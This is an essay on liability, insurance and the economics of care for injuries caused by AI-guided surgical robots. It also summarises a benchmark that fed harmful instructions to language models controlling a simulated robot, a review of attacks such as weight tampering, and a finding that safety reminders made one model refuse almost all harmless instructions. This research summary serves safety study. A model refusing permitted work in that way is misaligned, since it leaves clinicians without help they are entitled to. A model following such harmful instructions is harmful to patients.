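Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured company is legally liable, so the patient still has to prove a claim. Such insurance helps when a company goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, but not when the patient cannot show what went wrong. To remove that burden, lawmakers would have to make companies strictly liable for any injury the robot causes, or require policies that pay the patient directly. Some American states have tried no-fault insurance for car accidents. Its designers hoped that less litigation would make insurance cheaper,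 but Vladeck says it has not worked as they expected.

### Treating the firms as one enterprise

Vladeck's own proposal keeps the courts but removes the question of fault. He was writing about driverless cars, and he would make the firms that designed, programmed and built the car strictly liable for crashes that nobody can reasonably trace to a defect. He argues that an injured person should not bear an unexplained loss, that the firms can spread the cost through their prices, that litigation would be cheaper, and that predictable liability would encourage innovation.

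Vladeck would also make the firms jointly liable by adapting a doctrine called common enterprise. Courts normally use it against closely related companies that have done something wrong together. He would apply it to separate companies that worked toward the same product, even if none of them did anything wrong. A patient injured by a surgical robot could then collect the full sum from either the device maker or the model developer, without showing whose training caused the bad movement. When both companies have trained the same weights, this approach works better than any attempt to divide those weights into layers.

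The proposal's weakness is that it covers only unexplained failures. A company could avoid the rule by offering an explanation, such as a surgeon's mistake, and the parties would then need the same experts to argue over whether the explanation was right. The rule would be simpler if it covered every injury the robot's movement caused, but companies would then also pay for some injuries that a careful surgeon would have prevented.

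In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue offers a more general test for when to hold a business liable without fault. He asks what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects such liability for AI financial advisers because a market crash hits all their clients at once and no insurer can cover the losses. The risks of a surgical robot are easier to reduce than those of a market crash, but they may also be hard to insure because many patients could be harmed at once.

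### What insurers sell now

The best-known malpractice policy for autonomous medical AI covers Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah. The state agreed in October 2025 to relax its licensing rules for a 12-month pilot. According to Fortune (2026), the pilot covers 190 common medicines, and Doctronic says its policy holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. A doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the software can handle that category alone. iatroX (2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the state's register still listed a clinician as authorising every request, so the policy had apparently not yet covered prescribing without review.

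Utah has since made insurance a general condition for companies in its medical pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that, before enrolling any patients, these companies must self-insure or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes risks from the AI's decisions. They also may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Telecare Aware reported that Doctronic had done this, disclaiming all responsibility for harmful outcomes in its terms of service even though it had bought malpractice insurance.

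The insurance does not settle who is liable. A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and patients keep their usual right to sue. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says Doctronic's policy might be a sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability. But he also describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents.

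Doctronic's policy is weak evidence that a surgical robot could get similar cover, because renewing a prescription for a familiar medicine is much less risky than cutting tissue. Pearl Health's *The Missing Market* describes one broader product, a policy that Armilla launched in 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's insurance market. It covers losses when a model invents information, gets worse over time or otherwise departs from expected behaviour.

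Other insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to add standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. If the robot's model counts as generative, a device maker with this exclusion might discover after an injury that it has no cover. Hospitals and surgeons also have reason to check their policies. *AI in Healthcare* (2025), from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, warns that policies written before AI may not suit the new risks.

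### One error in many hospitals

Insurers can price ordinary surgical mistakes because surgeons mostly make them independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, each with a 1% chance per year of causing one $2 million injury. The insurer should expect ten injuries a year, costing $20 million. If the injuries are independent, the chance of 20 or more in a year is about 0.3%, so $40 million will nearly always cover the year's claims.

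Suppose instead that the injuries come from faulty updates. In 19 years out of 20 nothing happens, but in the other year an update injures 200 patients before anyone withdraws it. The average is still ten injuries a year, but the insurer needs $400 million for the bad year. It has to charge for keeping that much money available, or limit what it will pay. Covering several device makers may not spread the risk if their robots all use the same general-purpose model.

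Insurers also can't rely much on past claims to set the price, because most concern older versions of the model. An insurer could reduce the danger by requiring companies to install each update in a few hospitals first. A public fund can also borrow after a bad year and repay the money from later levies, while a private insurer might fail.

### Whether a fund makes companies less careful

The main objection to a fund is that it weakens companies' motive to prevent injuries. If every device maker pays the same levy per operation, one that spends $200,000 to add a compulsory stop before each cut pays as much as a competitor that doesn't. The surgeon Jeffrey Singer (2026), in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, argues that liability should follow control, with manufacturers responsible for defects in the systems they design, train and update. Under a flat levy, the amount a manufacturer pays doesn't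 depend on whether its systems are defective.

Supporters can reply that a fund could charge each company according to the injuries its robots cause, much as car insurers charge more after an accident. New Zealand does something similar for work injuries by letting employers take over their own staff's claims. According to Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*, employers who do this get up to 90% off their work levy, which gives them a direct reason to prevent injuries.

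This reply is good, but it works better for large device makers than for small ones, whose injury records depend heavily on luck. The record may also arrive too late, after the developer has replaced the model that caused the injuries. And if the fund charges the developer and the device maker separately, it has to decide which one caused each injury, which brings back much of the expense the fund was meant to avoid. The fund could instead charge both according to the finished robot's record.

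If every hospital reported to a national fund, the fund would have better evidence than any single hospital. It could collect data on the 9,000 or more operations per version needed to show that an update had doubled the rate of wrong targets. It could also pay the patient first and then sue a company that had been careless, so the patient would not have to wait for the lawsuit, although someone would still have to pay for it.

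### The gallbladder patient's compensation

In New Zealand, ACC would very probably accept the gallbladder patient's claim, because a surgeon supervised the operation, the cut plainly caused the injury, and losing part of the common bile duct is not an ordinary consequence of having a gallbladder removed. If the claim took the average time, the patient would get a decision in about six weeks and the first weekly payment after four or five months. ACC generally pays 80% of lost earnings, up to NZ$2,466.20 a week (Libatique, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*), or at most about NZ$128,000 for the year off work. ACC would also help pay for treatment and rehabilitation, but the patient would receive no ordinary damages for pain and no payment from the surgeon, the hospital or the two companies.

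An American fund modelled on the vaccine program would probably take two or three years. The vaccine program caps payments for pain at $250,000 but doesn't cap payments for medical costs. If $600,000 of the $2 million loss were for pain, the patient would receive $1.65 million and keep all of it, because the fund pays the lawyer separately. A patient who won the full $2 million in court and paid a third to a lawyer would keep about $1.33 million.

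Vladeck's rule, as he wrote it, might not help the patient, since the missing stop obviously explains the injury. If lawmakers extended the rule to every injury a robot causes, the patient could collect $2 million from either company, probably through a settlement.

If the law only required companies to carry liability insurance, the patient would still have to win a claim against an insured company, and the policy would have to be large enough to pay it. Suppose the device maker alone was liable, had $20 million of cover for the year and no other money, and the same update had injured 30 patients as badly as this one. Their losses would total $60 million, so each patient would receive about a third of what they were owed.

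## Who could have prevented the injury, and how that is proved

All of these views except no-fault compensation depend partly on who could have prevented the injury. Supporters of clinician liability point to the stop pedal, and supporters of developer liability point to the model's training. There is some evidence on what each party can do, though much of it comes from simulations or from outside surgery. The patient also has to prove what went wrong in a particular operation, and the companies hold most of the records.

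### What the choice of model can prevent

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models by connecting each one to a simulated robot in a patient room. The robot had 11 skills, such as picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, push a patient out of bed or give one patient another's medicine. A separate model then judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

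The average violation rate was 54.4%, but models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models. Newer and larger models generally did better. Many models had trouble refusing instructions that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine. A model's violation rate had no overall link to how often it refused harmless instructions, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything.

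The robot and the instructions were the same each time, so the differences came from the models. A developer can evidently prevent some harmful behaviour through training, and a device maker can avoid some by choosing a different model. Correcting a badly chosen model afterwards seems harder. Reminders to behave responsibly lowered the 17 worst models' average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and further medical training lowered the rate in seven of 14 models.

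These results are weak evidence about surgical skill. The gallbladder surgeon gave a proper instruction, and the robot confused two ducts. A model could refuse all 270 harmful instructions and still make that mistake. Nakao and Takemoto judged only written plans and assumed that the robot would carry out each step correctly, so the test involved no tissue or moving instruments. The 54.4% figure is also not an estimate of how often such a robot would injure someone, because hospital staff rarely give harmful instructions such as pushing a patient out of bed.

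### Failures that appear only in combination

Some faults appear only when parts are combined. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using two models of curette, a scraping tool, with certain versions of the TruDi software because the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists possible harms including damage to the patient's vision and the base of the skull, and gives the cause as a change in software design. Hospitals could keep the curettes and use them again after installing new software. The recall notice does not mention AI, but the case illustrates the problem because testing the curette alone would not have revealed the fault.

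Nakao and Takemoto found a similar effect in a small medical version of Google's Gemma model. It refused 7.0% of harmless instructions before they added the reminders and 96.3% afterwards. The reminders did not consistently have this effect on the other models. A device maker that added them as a precaution, without testing the result, could have ended up with a robot that refused almost every harmless instruction.

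*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use general-purpose models. It divides such a robot into seven parts, ranging from the program that interprets camera images to outside services such as cloud computing. A problem in one part can first show up in another. For instance, if an attacker tampers with the model's weights, the arm may move dangerously even though its motors work properly. The review is mainly about attacks and leaks of private data, so it does not show how often ordinary accidents begin this way.

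The device maker is usually the only party that can test the whole combination before sale, which is a good reason to hold it liable. There are signs that such testing misses many faults. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* cites a research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But recalls have many causes, and the figures do not show how many of these resulted from combining parts.

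### How well people supervise machines

A stop pedal helps only if the surgeon notices the mistake in time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the right rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group was right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Approving a target on the robot's screen is a similar task, so even experienced surgeons may approve a wrong target.

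A person monitoring a movement also has to react in time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control when prompted. The median was about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. People tend to react faster in an emergency, and the study didn't include one. But the drivers got a signal to take over, whereas the gallbladder surgeon had about three seconds and no signal that anything was wrong.

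Neither experiment gives a failure rate for surgeons, but they make it doubtful that a more careful surgeon would have pressed the pedal in time. The surgeon had a much better chance of preventing the injury before approving the target. The device maker decided how much time the surgeon had. A compulsory stop before each cut would have given the surgeon as long as necessary.

### Mracek and the malfunction doctrine

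A patient who sues over a defective product must prove the defect and show that it caused the injury. Roland Mracek failed to do this even though the robot in his operation had stopped working.

In June 2005 Mracek's surgeon began removing his cancerous prostate with a da Vinci robot at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania. During the operation, the robot displayed error messages. The team restarted it several times, and a representative of its maker, Intuitive Surgical, came to the operating room to help, but they could not get it working properly. The surgeon stopped using the robot and finished with ordinary keyhole instruments, which took about 45 minutes to set up. A week later Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding. He also had lasting erectile dysfunction and severe pain, and he blamed the delay and the change of method.

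In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Mracek offered no expert report. He argued that a jury could see for itself that a robot that flashes error messages and shuts down is defective. Judge Kelly (2009) disagreed, contrasting two earlier cases. Jurors could judge a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades without help, but they needed an expert to judge the bumper of a bread truck, and a surgical robot is more complex than a bumper.

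Kelly considered the lack of evidence on causation even more damaging. Erectile dysfunction is a known risk of prostate surgery, and nothing in the records showed that Mracek would have avoided it if the robot had worked. His urologist had called the operation "very successful". On appeal, Judge Barry upheld the decision on this ground in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010) and did not need to decide whether the missing expert report would have defeated the claim by itself.

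Mracek had also relied on the malfunction doctrine, which lets a patient prove a defect indirectly. In Pennsylvania, the patient must show that the product malfunctioned and present evidence ruling out abnormal use and other reasonable explanations. The jury may then infer that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer, even if nobody can identify the faulty part. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* has a similar rule for accidents of a kind that ordinarily result from a product defect, such as a new car's steering wheel coming off in the driver's hands.

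A patient who relies on the doctrine still needs evidence. Intuitive argued that many things could have caused Mracek's injuries, because robotic surgery involves so many decisions by the surgeon and so much other equipment. Kelly accepted this, and Barry added that a patient cannot rely on guesswork.

A more recent decision from the same appeals court is more favourable to patients. Marshall Dennehey's *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc.* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a man who shot himself in the leg and claimed it happened because his pistol was too easy to fire. The trial judge excluded his experts' opinions on what had caused the shot and then ruled for the manufacturer. The appeals court reversed the ruling for the manufacturer because a jury could work out the cause from the remaining evidence. Judge Bibas wrote that "not every hard question is too hard for the jury". A robot is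 much more complex than a pistol, but a clear video of an operation might still let jurors decide some questions without an expert.

The gallbladder patient has nearly the opposite problem from Mracek. Nobody doubts that the cut caused the injury, but it is hard to call it a malfunction. The robot displayed no errors and cut the duct that the surgeon had approved. Surgeons working by hand sometimes cut the same duct, so the accident is not of a kind that ordinarily results from a defective product. The surgeon's quick approval is another reasonable explanation for the injury. The doctrine would suit a case in which the arm swung into the liver without anyone approving the movement.

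Even then, the doctrine would help mainly against the device maker. A jury that infers a defect somewhere in the robot can hold the seller of the whole robot liable, but it still does not know whether the defect was in the model.

### The TruDi lawsuits

Two Texas lawsuits over TruDi illustrate how hard it can be to find the cause of an injury. Surgeons rely on TruDi to show where their instruments are. It is not a robot, because the surgeon moves the instruments, and its AI seems to be built for navigation rather than general use. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi's software, partly to plot a path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

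In June 2022, Erin Ralph had a balloon procedure to widen a sinus opening. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, Marc Dean, who injured an artery that supplies the brain. She had a stroke, and doctors removed part of her skull to relieve the swelling. Donna Fernihough had a stroke after Dean used TruDi in a similar operation in May 2023. According to Reuters, her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases, which were still pending in February 2026.

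Before suing, Ralph tried to find out whether to blame her surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, or the navigation system. She obtained a sworn statement from Dean, the surgeon, and questioned a representative of the monitoring company. According to her lawyer, Dean's records showed that he did not know he was near the artery, and the monitoring equipment seemed to have worked. She then asked to question Acclarent about the AI, including who had supplied it.

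The trial court allowed this, but an appeals court overruled it in June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, held that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. He pointed out that she already had information suggesting a defect, including complaints from surgeons and a recall. Acclarent had also offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier. Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*, a law firm's note on the case, still expects other courts to allow questions about AI suppliers, as the trial court did.

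The ruling did not prevent Ralph from suing, but she had to choose her defendants before she could see most of the evidence. She sued Acclarent and others. In January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, her lawyers asked the court to order Dean, who was not a defendant, to provide evidence. The parties also dispute who made TruDi. Acclarent says it only distributed the product, although the FDA's recall notice lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer". Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth, where Fernihough had sued, urged the parties in an AI surgery case to settle a dispute over evidence themselves.

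Public injury reports are a poor substitute for a company's own records. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI, and at least 100 in the four years after. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so the number of reports per operation may have risen much less. The FDA also warns that several reports can describe the same incident and that reports alone cannot establish the cause. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The 2023 recall does not establish the cause either, because it concerned curettes and both women were having balloon procedures.

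### Records that separate the causes

A robot's log could provide much of the information Ralph wanted. If the robot records what passes between the model, the device maker's software, the motors and the surgeon, an expert can look for the first stage that received correct information and produced a wrong result.

To show who could have prevented the injury, an expert needs the images exactly as the model received them, the model's raw commands, the commands that reached the motors, and the arm's actual position and force. An ordinary video of the operation is not enough. The robot should also record each approval, pause and pedal press, and timestamp all of these records with the same clock. It should record the exact versions of the model and the device maker's software too, because the model's developer or the device maker may have changed its part since the sale.

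Suppose the model sends a command to stop two millimetres from the duct, the motors receive the same command, and the arm moves five millimetres too far. The fault is probably in the arm. If the motors received a different command, the fault is more likely in the device maker's software. If the model sent the wrong command, the log won't show which company's training caused the error, so the expert has to run the recording through versions of the model, changing one layer of training at a time.

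An expert can compare the two versions without thousands more operations by replaying the same few seconds of the recording a hundred times on each. If the old version pauses in 90 of those runs and the new one in 20, the update changed how the model behaves with this patient's anatomy, though that alone does not make the new version defective.

A replay is also reliable only until the old and new versions make different decisions. If the old version moves left where the new one moved right, the recorded images no longer match what the old version's camera would have seen. An expert can therefore use a replay to test whether the old version would have paused, but needs a simulator or an animal organ to test what it would have done next.

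The companies must also keep the evidence. A version number is little use if the developer has deleted that version, and a hospital that overwrites its video after a month may erase evidence before the patient has found a lawyer. European courts will be able to presume a defect if a company disobeys an order to disclose evidence, but American patients depend more on judges' willingness to order disclosure and penalise missing records.

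### How jurors judge a clinician who follows or overrides AI

Even with a complete log, jurors have to decide whether the clinician acted reasonably. Several experiments have tested how AI advice affects that judgment, although they used short written cases instead of real trials.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed by chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The doctor who accepted advice to give standard care scored 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness, while the one who rejected it scored 4.74. Part of that gap reflects the treatment itself, since rejecting the advice meant giving a nonstandard dose. But doctors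 who gave the same dose scored about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The experiment repeated the design of Tobia and colleagues' *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which used American participants in 2020, and reached much the same result. German doctors also rated rejecting standard-care advice as less reasonable than accepting it.

Overriding a correct warning may be particularly risky for a clinician. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality that AI had found than for missing one without AI. In a later study by the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who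 missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. Hospitals often decide the order of these steps, so their choice can affect how a jury later sees their doctors.

These results might make surgeons less willing to stop a robot when they are unsure, and supervision depends on that willingness. A jury may be harsher on a surgeon who stops a robot that was about to cut correctly and then injures the patient by hand than on one who lets the robot make a mistake. The experiments were in radiology, so they cannot show how strong this effect would be in surgery.

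*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 2,191 people about surgical robots. About 63% blamed the manufacturer when a robot put a screw in the wrong part of a patient's spine and an investigation found that the surgeon had programmed it correctly. In *Robotic surgery*, a 2024 survey, 61.8% blamed the manufacturer for a malfunction outside the doctor's control. In another case from the 2022 survey, a robot made all the decisions in a cancer operation and could not manage a complication. Here 37% blamed the manufacturer, 23% the hospital and 33% the surgeon, even though the surgeon had only referred the patient.

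Participants could choose only one main culprit, and the list did not include a separate model developer. The result for the spinal screw also depends on the researchers' statement that the surgeon had done nothing wrong. In a real case, the surgeon would need the robot's log to prove that.

### The log in the gallbladder case

With a complete log, the gallbladder patient's lawyers could look for the following entries. Some record what happened in this case, and others would have been evidence against a different party.

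| Entry | Party it points to |
|---|---|
| The surgeon approved the correct duct, but the robot cut another | Device maker, and possibly the model developer |
| The surgeon approved the wrong duct after a few seconds | Surgeon |
| The model's command was correct, but the arm did not follow it | Device maker |
| In replays, the old version usually pauses and the new one does not | Model developer for the update, and device maker for installing it |
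| In replays, neither version pauses | Device maker, for relying on pauses |
| The surgeon pressed the pedal before the cut, but the scissors still closed | Device maker |
| Nobody opened the report of the near miss | Hospital |
| The robot had sent the device maker a record of the near miss | Device maker |

The actual robot saved only the video, the arm positions and the model's version number. The arm positions show that the robot went to the target the surgeon had approved, so a mechanical fault is unlikely. They also show when the arm stopped, and so roughly when the surgeon pressed the pedal. That was after the cut, but the driving experiment suggests that many attentive people would also have been too late. The surgeon's quick approval of the target is better evidence of carelessness.

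The version number shows which models to use when replaying the operation. If the old version usually pauses, the patient still needs the developer's test results and release notes to show that its staff knew about the change. If neither version pauses, the case against the developer is much weaker, because the patient would probably have suffered the same injury without the update.

If the robot had automatically sent the device maker a report and video of every emergency stop, including the near miss, the maker's engineers could have compared stops across hospitals and perhaps withdrawn the update. A company that chooses not to collect this information has a weaker excuse for not knowing about the danger.

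Some of the best evidence against the device maker would be in its design documents and emails. A robot log can show that the scissors closed without a compulsory stop, but not whether the engineers had considered one, what it would have cost or why they left it out. To prove those things, the patient needs the company's documents and probably an engineer to explain them to the jury.

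## How each allocation changes spending on safety in theory

A liability rule can also prevent injuries, because companies decide what to spend on safety partly based on what an injury would cost them. Economists have studied this since at least 1970, when Guido Calabresi published *The Costs of Accidents*. They usually aim to minimize the total cost of accidents, including both the harm and the money people spend to avoid it. On this view, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average.

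*Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the standard model. A company spends x on care, and an accident, which would do harm h, has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for every accident, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the best level out of self-interest. Under negligence, the court sets a required level of care. If the court requires the best level, the company complies because that is cheaper than paying for accidents, and it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

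Under strict liability, a court has less to work out because it only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also know how careful the company was and what further care would have achieved. If courts make mistakes about this, companies may spend too much on care to avoid losing a case they should have won.

Both rules work well in theory when one party controls the risk, but with a surgical robot, several parties do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to AI supply chains. It argues that liability should fall on the party that can reduce harm most cheaply, but that if several parties can each reduce it, any party the rule leaves out will tend to spend too little on safety.

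### A worked example

Suppose that an injury costs $2 million and that, without precautions, a robot causes one in 0.50% of operations. The expected loss is then $10,000 per operation. Three parties can each take one precaution, and the effects add up. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out the surgeon.)

- The developer can spend $300 to cut the risk by 0.10 percentage points, which avoids $2,000 of expected harm.
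- The device maker can spend $400 to cut it by 0.15 points, which avoids $3,000.
- The hospital can spend $500 to cut it by 0.05 points, which avoids $1,000.

Each precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, so the best outcome is for everyone to take precautions. The risk then falls to 0.20%, which leaves $4,000 of expected harm. The precautions cost $1,200, so the total cost is $5,200.

Suppose first that only one party is liable and that the parties make no deals with each other. The liable party takes its own precaution, and the other two spend nothing because injuries cost them nothing. If the device maker is liable, its $400 precaution lowers the risk to 0.35%, which leaves $7,000 of expected harm and a total cost of $7,400. The total is $8,300 if the developer is liable and $9,500 if the hospital is. The device maker is therefore the best choice if only one party can be liable,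 but the total is still $2,200 more per operation than if all three took precautions.

If each party instead pays a third of every loss, a precaution saves the party that takes it only a third of the harm avoided. The developer saves $667 by spending $300, and the device maker saves $1,000 by spending $400, so both take their precautions. The hospital would spend $500 to save itself $333, so it doesn't take its precaution, although doing so would save the three parties a combined $1,000. The total cost is $5,700.

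The hospital takes its precaution again under a negligence rule with correctly set standards. If it skips the precaution while the others comply, it is the only careless party and may owe the whole loss. With the risk at 0.25%, it would expect to pay $5,000 per operation to save $500. The other two have similar reasons to comply, so the total is $5,200. How the court would divide a loss among careless parties makes no difference here because nobody is careless. For the same reason, nobody compensates the patients who are still injured, and they bear the remaining $4,000.

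Costless bargaining has the same effect on care. If only the device maker is liable, the developer's precaution is worth $2,000 to the device maker and the hospital's is worth $1,000. The device maker can pay the developer a little over $300 and the hospital a little over $500 to take these precautions and still gain. Such deals are possible because the parties already do business with each other, though real contracts may look very different.

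| Who is liable | Who takes precautions | Remaining risk | Total cost per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alone | Hospital | 0.45% | $9,500 |
| Developer alone | Developer | 0.40% | $8,300 |
| Device maker alone | Device maker | 0.35% | $7,400 |
| Each pays a third | Developer and device maker | 0.25% | $5,700 |
| Anyone careless, with correct standards | All three | 0.20% | $5,200 |
| Any one party, with costless bargaining | All three | 0.20% | $5,200 |

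### Which assumptions matter most

The case for making several parties liable depends heavily on whether the effects of their precautions add up. Suppose the developer's precaution makes the robot pause more often, the device maker's is a compulsory stop before each cut, and both catch mostly the same mistakes. If the extra pauses cut the risk by only 0.01 points once the stop is in place, they cost $300 and prevent $200 of harm, so they are not worth having. The lowest possible total cost is then $6,900, when the device maker and the hospital both take precautions. Making the device maker alone liable costs only $500 more. Supporters of developer liability therefore need to point to something the device maker cannot easily do for itself, such as finding out how an update changed the model's general behaviour.

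Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, distinguished cases in which everyone should take care from cases in which only one party should. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, show how sharing strict liability can fail in the second kind of case. They imagine two component makers whose product does $90 of harm only if both components are defective. Each component has a two-in-three chance of being defective, which falls to one in three if its maker spends $16 on care. If one company takes care, the expected harm drops from $40 to $20, which is worth the $16. If the other does too, the expected harm drops by only another $10. So only one company should take care, but each prefers not to, because it would pay the full $16 and the other company would get part of the benefit.

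Guttel and Leshem find the opposite problem when one party's care makes the other's more valuable. If the court gives the more careful company a smaller share of the loss, both may spend too much competing for it. In the robot example, some of this competition would help. Suppose the hospital's share falls from a third to a quarter if it takes its precaution. Its expected payment then drops from $1,667 to $1,000, a saving of $667, which is more than the $500 the precaution costs.

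In negligence cases, courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that this test can leave everybody careless when several parties are involved. For instance, a robot might stop in time only if the model signals uncertainty and the device maker's software responds. If neither the model developer nor the device maker has done its part, each can truthfully say that its own care would not have prevented the injury. Both may escape liability, so neither has a reason to be the first to improve.

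That problem does not arise when the precautions' effects add up, but the patient may still be unable to prove causation. If only the device maker is careless, the risk is 0.35%, and its precaution would have prevented 0.15 percentage points of that, or about 43% of the injuries. The share is 33% if only the developer is careless and 20% if only the hospital is. All three shares are below 50%, so a patient who has only these averages cannot show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Any one of the three could then skip its precaution and expect to win in court. The $5,200 result therefore requires evidence about the individual operation, such as a complete log or a replay.

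The totals also leave out legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that these are a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If each party pays a third and every injured patient is compensated, legal costs of a dollar per dollar of compensation would add $5,000 per operation. The total would be $10,700, which is higher than with no liability and no precautions. Legal costs per dollar of compensation are probably lower for claims as large as $2 million than for the average claim, but the saving from better care has to be large to justify much litigation.

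### Companies that cannot pay

A start-up may not have $2 million. Suppose the device maker alone is liable and has only $200,000. Its precaution costs $400 and lowers the chance of losing that $200,000 by 0.15 percentage points, which is worth only $300 to the company. The company therefore doesn't take the precaution, the other two have no reason to act, and the total returns to $10,000. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had more than about $267,000.

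*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes therefore takes too little care, and it may also enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

Looking at one operation at a time understates the problem. If the start-up's robots perform 1,000 operations in a year, the precaution costs $400,000. The chance of at least one injury that year is 99.3% without the precaution and 97.0% with it. The start-up will almost certainly lose its $200,000 either way, so the precaution is worth only about $4,700 to it.

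Shavell finds that a negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing. In the single-operation example, if the other two parties comply and the device maker doesn't, the device maker has a 0.35% chance of losing its $200,000. That is an expected cost of $700, so it would rather spend $400 on the precaution. But this assumes that a careless company pays for every injury. If it pays only for the injuries its precaution would have prevented, the expected cost falls back to $300 and it takes no precaution.

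A poor company also has little reason to buy insurance. Fully insuring the robot without precautions would cost at least $10,000 per operation, and nine-tenths of that would cover losses the company could never have paid anyway. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), requiring companies to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money can keep small ones out of the market. Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful if insurers cannot observe what they do. An insurer that could check for the device maker's precaution could lower the premium by $3,000, which would give the device maker a reason to spend $400 on it.

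Joint and several liability makes the richer parties cover what the others cannot pay. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* notes that a claim is worth at least as much to the patient under this rule as when each party owes only its own share, which can change how much care the parties take. Suppose the developer, the hospital and the device maker are liable in equal shares for $2 million, and the device maker has only $200,000. The developer and the hospital would then pay $900,000 each, and the patient would collect the full amount instead of about $1.53 million. The hospital's $500 precaution would save it an expected $450 instead of $333, so it still would not take the precaution. If the precaution cost $400, the hospital would take it under joint and several liability but not if it owed only its own share. *Joint Tortfeasors* concludes more generally that neither rule always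 deters carelessness better, and that the result depends on how much the defendants can pay.

Joint liability might help more by giving the developer a reason to supervise its customer. The developer would save $1,350 per operation if the device maker took its $400 precaution, so the developer could insist on the precaution before supplying the model, or even pay for it. Hay and Spier studied a related case in which a product's buyers may be unable to pay for the harm they do to others. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), they found that it can be best to make the manufacturer pay what the buyers can't, but that holding only the buyers liable may be better if the buyers differ from each other.

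### When a weak safety rule lowers safety

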